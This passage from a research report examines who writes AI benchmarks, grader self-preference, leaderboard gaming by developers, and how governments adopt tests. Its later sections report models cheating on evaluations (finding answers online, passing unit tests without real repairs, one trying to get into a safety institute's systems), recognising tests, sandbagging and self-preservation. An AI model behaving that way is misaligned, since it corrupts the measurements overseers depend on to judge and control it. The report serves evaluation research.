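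On a test the size of SWE-bench Verified, that leaves 100 to 150 of the 500 problems. If a model's true score is 80%, the standard error is then 3 to 4 points, compared with 1.8 points on the full set. The split keeps evaluators from fitting their own setup to the test, but it makes the score less precise. It does not protect against a developer that has had all 500 problems since 2024 and may have tuned its model on them.

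The guide also recommends comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This helps evaluators notice when a hosting company has set up a model badly. But if evaluators keep adjusting until their scores match the developer's, they may also reproduce the developer's mistakes.

### AILuminate and formal standards

Singapore has gone further than the EU or the US in recommending tests by name. The tests it recommends in its Starter Kit include AILuminate, from the MLCommons consortium, whose members include developers, and CyberSecEval, which Meta wrote alone.

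A consortium makes it harder for one company to skew a test in favour of its own models. It offers less protection where the members' interests coincide. For example, they might all prefer a test that omits a kind of harm that every model handles badly.

AILuminate could gain legal weight if a formal standard incorporated it. Bodies such as ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, work by consensus among national delegations. Under Article 40 of the EU's AI Act, a developer that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties that standard covers. Europe's standards bodies could therefore give a consortium's test legal weight without a vote in parliament. A developer could still prove compliance another way.

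American standards work seems to favour methods for designing tests over fixed tests. NIST writes "zero drafts", early texts meant to speed up the development of formal AI standards. One will cover testing. In 2025 NIST described it as an overarching framework that would help people design suitable tests for their own systems and fit with ISO and IEC standards. A separate framework that NIST announced in August 2026 is also meant to be customisable. Users of such frameworks would choose their own benchmarks, so AILuminate would be one option among many.

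Another zero draft, published in July 2026, deals with public documentation of AI. It would be a natural place to ask companies to disclose who wrote and paid for the tests behind their published scores.

### The level each instrument has reached

Only the AI Act reaches the top level of adoption, and it does so for benchmarks in general. None of the instruments below puts a particular benchmark above "recommended".

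| Instrument | Level of adoption | Who chooses the tests | Effect on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 51 and 55 and Annex XIII | Written into law as a kind of evidence, with no test named | The Commission when it classifies a model, the developer when it evaluates one | Stricter duties for a model with high-impact capabilities |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | Recommended as a method, with no test named | The developer and its outside evaluators | A voluntary way to comply with the Act |
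| NIST AI 800-2 | Recommended as a method, in draft | The evaluator | No legal duty |
| GSA's agreement with CAISI | None yet, but could lead to purchase requirements | GSA, with CAISI's advice | No published test requirement |
| International network's guide | Recommended as a method, with Inspect and Moonshot as sources of tests | The evaluator | No legal duty |
| Singapore's Starter Kit | Recommended by name, including AILuminate and CyberSecEval | IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation | No legal duty |
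| NIST's zero draft on testing | None yet; a proposed framework for a formal standard | The user of the standard | No legal duty |

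## Does the author of a benchmark change what it measures?

A developer that writes a benchmark could choose a subject, questions and marking rules that help its own models. Three OpenAI benchmarks in the British catalogue show little sign of this in the choice of questions. OpenAI rejected science questions that its own models could answer, and a model from its rival Anthropic came first when OpenAI launched its test of office work. The evidence of bias is stronger for marking, because AI models often favour their own answers when they mark.

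### Which skills and risks to test

A developer benefits when popular tests cover what its models do well, and it has little commercial reason to publicise what they might do wrong. OpenAI's GDPval covers professional work, a market the company wants to sell to. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) selects occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP, taking the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mainly digital if OpenAI's GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, as digital.

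An outsider can check these rules, which don't obviously favour OpenAI over Google or Anthropic but do favour AI models in general. GDPval leaves out manual work, and also office work that depends on tacit knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with colleagues. It also gives complete instructions, which real managers often don't. When OpenAI cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their length in a separate experiment, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval therefore probably overstates how much of a professional's job a model can do. Comparing companies' scores would not reveal this, because every developer benefits from it.

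*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared six benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice to find out which risks popular tests miss. The Code lists 13 capabilities and nine "propensities", or behavioural tendencies, that matter for systemic risk. The researchers read public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to see which benchmarks the companies used, and picked five with some relevance to the Code's list. They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions from experts.

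Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled all 194,955 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tests. Its labels agreed well with those that human experts had given to 597 of the questions. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

| Category in the Code of Practice | Questions that test it |
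|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false things as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of reliability | 36,258 |
| Offensive cyber abilities | 31 |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Copying or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

Two more categories, collusion and conflict between AI systems, had no questions. When Prandi and colleagues gave each benchmark equal weight, hallucination accounted for an average of 61.6% of the relevant questions, unreliability 31.2% and discriminatory bias 17.2%. These shares total more than 100% because one question can have several labels. The paper's tables differ by about 2% on the hallucination count, which is too little to matter here.

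The large numbers are less impressive than they look. More than 88,000 of the hallucination labels belong to MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, where the researchers counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. But a student who picks the wrong year for a battle hasn't necessarily invented anything. The zeros are more reliable, though they partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. All six are question-and-answer tests, and a multiple-choice exam can't show whether a model would copy itself to another server.

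Company authorship does not explain these gaps well. University researchers wrote MMLU and the bias test BBQ, which together supply 89% of the questions. Developers wrote some of the tests that address the empty categories, including Google DeepMind's self-proliferation and stealth tests in Inspect Evals. But developers did influence the result, because Prandi and colleagues chose benchmarks that companies mention in public. The gaps may therefore reflect what developers like to report as much as which tests exist.

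### Which tasks to keep

Benchmark authors usually write more questions than they need and discard some. A developer that wanted a flattering score could keep the questions its own model gets right. OpenAI instead discarded questions its own model got right when it built FrontierScience, the science test in CAISI's comparisons.

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI worked with 42 former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads, who wrote short-answer problems, and 45 scientists, who wrote longer research tasks. The writers tried their drafts on OpenAI's internal models. If a model solved an olympiad problem, the writer had to change the problem. If a model did well on a research task, the writer discarded or substantially changed the task. Wang and colleagues expect this to bias the test against those models.

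The bias could be large. Suppose OpenAI's model and a rival's are equally good. Each solves 100 of 200 draft questions, including 80 that both solve and 20 that the other can't. If OpenAI removes every question its own model solved, its model scores 0% on the remaining 100 and the rival's scores 20%.

The real effect must be smaller, because writers revised many questions instead of removing them and the filtering was only partial. CAISI has also run the test on newer models than the ones OpenAI used for filtering. Still, a new OpenAI model may share some of an older one's weaknesses. That could be one reason GPT-5.5 did worse against Anthropic's models on FrontierScience than on GPQA, the science test written by academics.

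OpenAI may have had a selfish reason for this choice too. If its current models do poorly on a test, the next ones have room to improve, which makes for good publicity. OpenAI also has more access to the test than its rivals do. The writers produced more than 700 questions, and OpenAI published 160 of them and kept the rest to check for contamination. Its rivals have to trust that it won't train on the unpublished questions.

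OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first when the test was published, scoring 77% on the olympiad problems, one point ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. But OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 at a higher reasoning setting ("xhigh") than the other reasoning models ("high"). GPT-5.2's score ranged from 67.5% to 77.1% depending on how much it reasoned, so a one-point lead could easily have come from the setting. Other companies' models may not have had a higher setting to use. CAISI avoids this problem by running the test itself.

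### What counts as success

Each FrontierScience research task has a ten-point marking scheme, and an answer with seven or more points counts as a success. This threshold can change how models rank. A model that gets six points on every task has a success rate of 0%, while one that gets seven points on half the tasks and none on the rest has a success rate of 50%, although its average is 3.5 points. An author that had seen every model's marks could choose the threshold that put its own model first.

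Wang and colleagues do not report that anyone did this, and OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5.2, scored 25% on the research tasks, the same as the older GPT-5. No human experts took the test, so nobody knows whether 25% would be a good score for a scientist.

In HealthBench, doctors defined what counts as a good answer. OpenAI developed the benchmark, which contains 5,000 health conversations, with 262 doctors from 60 countries, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The doctors wrote tens of thousands of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the answer tells the user to seek emergency care. Each criterion has a weight, and some subtract points for bad advice.

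The weights given to a benchmark's criteria can decide which answer scores higher. Suppose one answer about chest pain urges the user to call an ambulance but is hard to follow, and another is clear but never mentions an ambulance. The first scores higher if emergency advice is worth eight points and clarity four, but lower if those weights are swapped. *GAPS* (2025) criticises HealthBench for giving no clear reason why some criteria count for more than others, and for not linking the criteria to medical evidence. *GAPS* presents a competing benchmark, but readers can check its criticism against HealthBench's published criteria.

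Doctors also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors and found a split verdict in 22.5% of cases. Differences between doctors accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case.

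Hiring stricter or more lenient doctors from the same pool would therefore have changed the scores very little. OpenAI had more influence over the choice of criteria. It could also have made the verdicts more consistent by adding detail to the conversations, since missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors would disagree.

For GDPval, OpenAI defined success as doing at least as well as a professional. Experts in each occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a professional and said which was better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch, matching or beating the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The experts particularly liked Claude's formatting and slide layouts, while GPT-5 did best on accuracy. If OpenAI had asked the experts to judge only accuracy, its own model might have won.

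OpenAI also tried to give Claude a fair chance by using Anthropic's own app, so that Claude could use a new feature for creating files. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, and Grok sometimes gave its own name. An expert who recognised a model could have favoured or penalised it. Even so, OpenAI would be unlikely to have published this result if it had designed the test to favour its own models.

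### Which model marks the answers

Human marking is too expensive for most testers, and AI graders cost far less. OpenAI collected nine expert comparisons for each of GDPval's 220 public tasks, and each comparison took more than an hour. That comes to about 2,000 hours for a single model, or roughly a year of one expert's working time.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 marks the answers models give on HealthBench. OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with physicians' and reported a macro-F1 score of 0.709, where 1 means perfect agreement. Borgohain and Mariathas note that the grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the check on 3,000 of the marked answers and got 0.707. It then used OpenAI's criteria and grader to judge the medical answers in Google's search results, so OpenAI's idea of a good answer already influences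 judgements about a competitor's product.

A grader with good agreement on average can still favour one company. Suppose it marks 100 answers from each of two companies and gets 20 wrong for each. If 15 of the errors on the first company's answers help that company and five hurt it, its score rises by ten points. If the second company gets the reverse, its score falls by ten. The grader is right 80% of the time for both companies but has created a 20-point gap between them.

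AI models tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question, with authorship hidden. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven did, by 1.22 places on average. Because all the models ranked the same answers, writing better answers could not by itself produce this gap.

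Telling the models who had written each answer slightly reduced their bias toward their own answers, so a preference for a named brand can't be the cause. In longer conversations with simulated patients, the bias was about half as large. Ansari and colleagues compared AI models only with one another, so a model that ranked its own answer unusually high may sometimes have been right.

HealthBench's yes-or-no criteria leave less room for bias than a ranking does. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models mark one another on HealthBench. They compared each grader's marks with the majority verdict of five AI models and adjusted for how strict the grader was overall. The table shows how many points out of 100 two of the graders added or took away.

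| Who wrote the answers | Marked by GPT-5 | Marked by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | +4.6 | +1.9 |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +2.0 | +1.5 |
| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick | +2.5 | +1.4 |
| OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B | −1.5 | −0.3 |
| Google's Gemma 3 27B | −2.6 | −0.1 |

GPT-5 gave itself the biggest bonus, but it also gave Claude one, so its lead over Claude grew by only 2.6 points. Claude gave GPT-5 a slightly larger bonus than it gave itself. Llama 4 Maverick, which is not among the graders in the table, showed no self-preference on HealthBench. A bonus of a few points still matters because leading models often score that close together.

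These results don't show whether HealthBench's usual grader, GPT-4.1, is fair to OpenAI's competitors, because Pombal and colleagues did not test it. GPT-4.1 rarely marks its own answers now that newer models have replaced it, so the more relevant danger is that it may favour other OpenAI models. GPT-5 did not favour GPT-oss-120B in this experiment, but marked it down. The five-model panel is also an imperfect standard, and if it undervalued GPT-5's answers, part of the bonus was deserved.

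Clear criteria do not always remove the bias. Pombal and colleagues also had models judge whether computer programs passed specific tests, where the correct verdict was known. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed program of its own as one from an unrelated model, though 97% of its verdicts were right overall. FrontierScience's olympiad problems should be less prone to this bias, because the grader is given the correct answer and only has to decide whether the model's answer matches.

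Other researchers have found little self-preference. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, uses several AI models as graders and reports that they had no strong tendency to be lenient with models from their own families. The amount of self-preference probably depends on the grader, the subject and how answers are marked, so a result from one benchmark is weak evidence about another.

OpenAI published evidence against its own automated grader for GDPval, which it built on GPT-5 as a cheaper alternative to human experts. The grader agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Chance alone would produce agreement about half the time, so this gap is larger than it looks. The grader agreed with the experts less when it marked capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to models' preference for their own answers,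 and they recommend using human experts instead. A public body that used the automated grader to save money would lose much of the protection that made GDPval's launch result convincing.

### Where a worrying score begins

A safety score needs a threshold before anyone can act on it. For example, a model might attempt blackmail in 1% of the scenarios in Anthropic's Agentic Misalignment test. Somebody has to decide whether 1% is acceptable, and a developer that wants to release the model has a reason to say yes. The answer should also depend on how many people use the model, because a rate that looks small in a test could mean thousands of incidents among millions of users.

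There is little evidence on how benchmark authors handle this. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry. One said it was generally unclear what a bad score meant, because it had no definite consequences. He thought companies often publicised safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign. Another worried that such tests could give developers a false sense of safety.

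Industry participants said they based their real decisions on internal tests, red-teaming and records of how people use the product, not on published benchmarks. If that is common, whoever writes a public safety test may have less influence than the test's prominence suggests. Companies would then be making the most important choices internally, where outsiders can't examine them.

Li and colleagues also found problems that have little to do with commercial interests. One participant, an academic who worked on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what counted as harm. Only one of the five participants regularly updated a benchmark after publishing it. The others lacked the money, the data or any sign that people were using their work. The five were volunteers, found mostly through the researchers' own contacts, so the study can't show how common these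 views are, but it suggests that academics and companies face some of the same difficulties.

### Paying for a test: FrontierMath

A developer can also gain influence over a test that it pays others to write. Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems for AI models. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI funded the work and that the two organisations agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. OpenAI announced o3 at the end of 2024 and advertised the model with its FrontierMath result. In January 2025, critics attacked Epoch AI for waiting so long to disclose the funding.

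OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems. The promise suggests that it could see at least some of them. Access can help a developer even if it keeps such a promise. Its staff can adjust the model's instructions and tools to suit the areas of mathematics covered and the form of the answers, which a competitor without access would have to guess.

Branford and Kraft write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". That overstates the case against o3's score. They offer no evidence that OpenAI broke its promise, and secret sponsorship doesn't make the mathematicians' answers wrong. But the secrecy did do harm, because people who relied on the test had no reason to ask what OpenAI had seen. A separate score on problems OpenAI had never seen would have addressed much of the criticism.

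A catalogue that recorded only who wrote each test would list FrontierMath as independent of developers and HealthBench as OpenAI's own work. However, OpenAI's authorship of HealthBench was public from the start, and hundreds of doctors wrote its criteria.

### Do academic tests have the same gaps?

Many of the faults in developers' tests also appear in academic ones. MMLU and BBQ contain almost nothing about loss of control, and the unfair tests in SWE-bench Verified came from the academics' original design. Disputed definitions are common across the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed. Company authorship can't be the only cause of these faults, but it could make some of them worse.

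To measure whether a developer's test favours its own model, a researcher could compare that model's lead over a rival on two tests of the same skill:

H = (lead on the developer's test) − (lead on an independent test)

A positive H suggests a home advantage. CAISI's July scores allow a rough calculation for GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, with FrontierScience as OpenAI's test and GPQA as the independent one:

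H = (79.0 − 83.0) − (95.5 − 92.9) = −6.6

We would expect this negative result if OpenAI's filtering had hurt its own models. But the two tests differ in difficulty, and GPQA is so close to saturation that no model can lead by much. Chance could also account for several of the 6.6 points.

A better experiment would have a developer's team and a university team each write a test of, say, graduate-level chemistry, with the same brief and budget. A third party would then run several companies' models on both tests in the same harness, and human experts would mark the answers. If models scored around 80% and their results were independent, each test would need about 5,600 questions to have a good chance of detecting a three-point home advantage. Models tend to fail on the same questions, which would reduce the number needed, but FrontierScience's 100 olympiad problems are far too few.

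Studying which subjects benchmarks leave out requires a different comparison. Researchers could repeat the work of Prandi and colleagues on a larger sample, record who wrote and paid for each benchmark, and compare company and academic tests from the same years. They should include tests in which models act as agents, since many of the most serious risks can only appear in those tests.

Neither comparison would reveal benchmarks that developers wrote but never released. OpenAI published GDPval even though a competitor's model scored highest, but nobody outside the company knows whether it withheld other benchmarks on which its own models did worse. Drug companies can withhold trials with unfavorable results in the same way. Published benchmarks would be a fair sample only if developers committed to publishing each one before they saw how their own models scored.

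## Do developers and their models game tests that count?

In 2025, Meta advertised its Llama 4 model with the ranking of a version the public could not download. AI models also try to cheat on tests, including tests that governments run. But no documented case shows that a government caused gaming by adopting a benchmark, and commercial competition is enough to explain what companies have done so far.

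### When a developer wants a low score

A high score on a coding or science benchmark helps sell a model. Silas Alberti, who works on evaluations at the coding company Cognition, told The Information that evaluations are important for "convincing customers". A high score on a test of dangerous abilities can cost the developer money, because the developer may have to add safeguards, which are expensive and annoy customers when they block harmless requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the company's three new models as "High" in hacking and in biological and chemical risk, and describes the safeguards OpenAI built for them.

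| What the test measures | Score that helps the developer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, science or office work | High | It sells the model |
| Hacking or knowledge of biological weapons | Often low | The developer needs fewer safeguards and may face fewer restrictions |
| Honesty, or refusing harmful requests | High | It reassures customers and officials |

The same company may therefore want to raise its score for software repair and lower its score for hacking, although the two draw on many of the same skills. The incentive to score low is limited, since a security firm may prefer a model that hacks well. OpenAI also gave its own models the higher rating under a framework it wrote. There is no documented case of a developer deliberately lowering a score on a dangerous-capability test.

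A model can also score low because of its safeguards, without anyone intending to mislead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passes some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable 5 refused nearly all of Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions, so its score on those subjects is very weak evidence of what it could do with the safeguards off.

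### Raising a score without a better model

A developer can train a model on tasks that resemble the test. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with and without data from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes. Increasing that data from none to 70% of the training mix raised the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its results on other tasks improved little. The Arena's organisers object that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI grader, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would climb in the real ranking. The experiment is still good evidence that practice on similar questions can raise a score much more than it raises general ability.

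A developer can also report only the tests on which its model did well, as DeepSeek may have done with V4, or choose a harness that helps its model. On Terminal-Bench, which tests agents that work by typing commands, *Benchmarks as Software* found that moving an OpenAI model from OpenAI's own Codex tool to another harness lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the drop came mostly from the slower harness running out of time. Testing with Codex is fair, since customers use it too, but the score becomes misleading when a developer compares it with a rival's score from a slower harness.

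### The Llama 4 that people voted for

LMArena runs Chatbot Arena, where users send a prompt to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Developers advertise Arena scores as they do benchmark scores, although the Arena has no fixed tasks and so isn't strictly a benchmark. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, its head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, announced that an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model had scored 1417 on the Arena. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced the announcement on his blog.

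That version ranked second. The ordinary Maverick, which anyone could download, ranked 32nd a few days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The experimental version wrote longer answers with more formatting and emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the scores for length and formatting, the experimental version fell from second to fifth, so style accounted for some of its success. Many models on the list had nearly the same score, so the gap between second and 32nd exaggerates the difference between the two versions.

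LMArena released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it promised to tighten its rules and said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that the rules had not expressly forbidden customised versions. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the entry's name. Meta may not have broken any rule, but a customer who chose Llama 4 for its ranking got a different model from the one ranked.

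Al-Dahle denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun had played almost no part in Meta's language models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. So he may have known about the benchmarks only from colleagues, though his account fits what LMArena had already found.

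### How much does it help to enter many versions?

Meta had tested many versions on the Arena before the launch. Singh and colleagues analysed about two million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, and a sample of votes they collected from the site in early 2025. They counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google. Developers could withdraw versions that did badly, and the public never saw those scores.

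Picking the best of several scores inflates the result even when the versions are identical, because the highest score is partly luck. On average, the higher of two scores from identical versions is 0.56 standard errors above the true score, and the highest of 27 is about 2 standard errors above it.

The researchers tried this on the real site with two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from the Canadian company Cohere. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Margins of error of about 20 points either way imply a standard error of roughly 11. A company that entered 27 identical copies could then expect to gain about 22 points from luck.

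LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the two copies overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because developers benefit from noise when they pick their best score. LMArena's better argument is that new votes keep coming in afterwards, and a lucky score drifts back towards the true one. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 versions and 3,000 votes.

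The paper's simulation suggests a larger gain, but the organisers point out that the researchers chose the spread between versions themselves. The paper also reports the result inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena's figure is probably the better estimate of how much luck contributes.

Real differences between versions can matter more. The researchers entered two versions of Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release according to Cohere's internal tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, a gap of about 2.2 standard errors, so voters probably preferred one of them. LMArena sees testing several versions as a benefit because it helps developers find their best model. That argument is reasonable if the developer then releases the winner, but Meta released a different version of Llama 4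 from the one that had come second.

Eight of the paper's 13 authors disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes with the companies the paper criticised. The authors believe that only some developers knew they could test many versions, and they found no private entries from academic labs. LMArena says that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may test many versions. After the dispute, it planned to mark a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, until 2,000 new votes came in. The new votes would help correct a score that was high by luck, but companies could still do what Willison complained about, which is to submit dozens of models and quietly retract all but the best.

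### Models that cheat on their own

A model can also cheat without anyone at the company telling it to. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have seen both submitters and models cheat. They take an entry down if the people who submitted it cheated, and they give a model zero for an attempt if it found a solution on the internet.

CAISI counts as cheating any solution that the evaluator did not intend, whether or not the model understood the rules, because the score is wrong either way. In late 2025, CAISI used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating, and its staff then confirmed each successful case by hand.

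| Test | Tasks | What the models did | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Found answers online | GPT-5: 3, o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Looked up a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 498 | Passed the unit tests without a real repair | o4-mini: 5 |

The effect on these scores was small. If CAISI had marked the cases as failures, GPT-5 would have lost at most 7.5 points on Cybench, where its lead over Kimi K2 Thinking was 33.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini would have lost one point. The search may have missed some cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common, and every model guessed an answer on at least one Cybench task, but no guess was correct.

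Other testers have seen larger effects. CAISI cites Scale AI, which found that models did about 15% worse once it blocked their access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks. Loopholes also make comparisons unfair, since a model that follows the intent of the instructions will score lower than an equally able model that exploits the loopholes.

UK AISI's more recent *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. UK AISI had accidentally made one task impossible, and a model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's systems. When the institute asked models about their cheating,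 the models described it as wrong less than half the time.

These are rates of attempted cheating, so they don't mean that 14.1% of GPT-5.4's score was false. UK AISI's staff read the records by hand before publishing a score, and to their knowledge no cheating has affected a published score. This review takes time and becomes harder as models find subtler ways to cheat.

Cheating has already spoiled one important measurement. METR (2026), an American nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same harness.

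| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them a robust measurement. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can be too harsh, because the model might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. Excluding cheating attempts removes most of the information about long tasks, and the margin of error then runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR relied on other evidence to judge the model, including benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

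### Can a model recognise a test?

A model that detects it is being tested could change its behaviour. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can detect this. The team, which included two UK AISI researchers, collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked 12 models which records came from tests.

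The researchers report the probability that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. Because the researchers asked the models directly, the results show that models can distinguish tests from real use better than chance, but not that they usually make this distinction unprompted or act on it.

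If models act differently when they recognise a test, scores could move in either direction. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* explains that a model might deliberately underperform on a dangerous-capability test to avoid restrictions, or behave unusually well on a test of honesty because good behaviour is a condition of release. A model might also behave worse than usual because it has worked out that nothing in the test is real.

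Suppose a model would attempt blackmail in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the test scenarios, the evaluator will measure a rate of 4%. An official who had set the limit at 5% would approve the model, although its true rate is twice the limit.

Researchers have shown that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform on tests. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier work in which leading models did badly on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general scores. A developer could use this to hide an ability from a regulator. The paper also cites a 2024 finding that some models underperform strategically without being told to.

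The evidence on how much test recognition changes ordinary scores is mixed. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering a model's internal signals of test awareness changed its safety-related behaviour. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that suppressing those signals in two models did not raise their measured rate of self-preservation. The rate should have risen if the models had been hiding the behaviour. A third model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, showed signs of awareness in 42.6% of cases and had a low self-preservation rate of 12.7%. The researchers couldn't tell whether it was well behaved or only acting that way because it recognised the test.

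A model that recognizes it is being tested can leave an evaluator without a usable score. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

### A formula for inflated scores

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, separate a model's score s from its true quality q:

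s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here ξ is predictable bias, such as from leaked answers or training for the test, and ε is random error. B is the benchmark's validity, which falls as its questions become too easy or too familiar to separate the best models.

Suppose model X has a quality of 70 and gains 8 points from training on similar tasks, while model Y has a quality of 74 and gains nothing. With no random error, X scores 78 and Y scores 74, so the weaker model ranks higher. Now suppose the typical random error is 2 points when B is 1. If half the questions leak and stop separating the models, B falls to 0.5 and the typical error doubles to 4 points. Adding good questions would shrink that error. But if X's training helps equally on the new questions, the 8-point bias would remain, and the bigger test could make the wrong ranking look more certain.

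Esposito and Zhang also argue that a developer has more reason to influence a benchmark when more money or regulation depends on the score. The same reasoning applies to training for the test. Suppose each extra point brings in $2 million in sales, and inflating a score by b points costs $0.25 million × b². The developer's profit from gaming, in millions, is

2b − 0.25b²

which is highest when b is 4. If a government starts to award contracts by score and each point is worth another $1 million, the best choice rises to 6. If high scores instead bring restrictions that cost $1 million a point, it falls to 2. Adoption could therefore reduce inflation on a test of hacking ability. If the restrictions cost more than the sales were worth, the developer would aim for a score below the model's true ability.

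Esposito and Zhang's argument depends on random error being independent of quality and bias, but a single leak can both inflate a score and make the test less precise. It also assumes that nothing else changes when the stakes rise. But more people check an important score, which makes gaming riskier, and LMArena announced stricter rules within days of the Llama 4 launch. A single q, like CAISI's single rating, also hides differences between a model's skills.

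The paper has no data on gaming, only on the pay of more than 1,000 professionals at micro1, a company that supplies experts to write and mark AI tests. The pay data support the claim that hard questions are expensive to write, but they can't show whether companies game tests more when the stakes rise. Micro1 would gain if governments followed the paper's advice and paid for more expert-written tests.

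### Has government adoption caused any gaming?

No documented case shows that government use of a benchmark has led developers or their models to game it. Meta customised Llama 4 for a ranking that mattered to customers and the press. OpenAI was already warning about leaks from SWE-bench Verified in 2024, before CAISI published any scores on the test. OpenAI used its FrontierMath result to advertise o3. Models have cheated on tests that governments ran, but they also cheat on private evaluators' tests. UK AISI attributes the differences in cheating between models largely to how developers train them.

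This is weak evidence that adoption is harmless. No particular benchmark has gone above the "recommended" level, so developers have had little to gain from gaming one to influence officials. Deliberately low scores would also be hard to notice, because developers don't advertise bad results and outsiders might mistake them for real weaknesses.

A before-and-after comparison could detect an effect. Researchers would need new held-out questions of the same kind as the public ones. For each model they would calculate a gap:

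G = (score on the public questions) − (score on the held-out questions)

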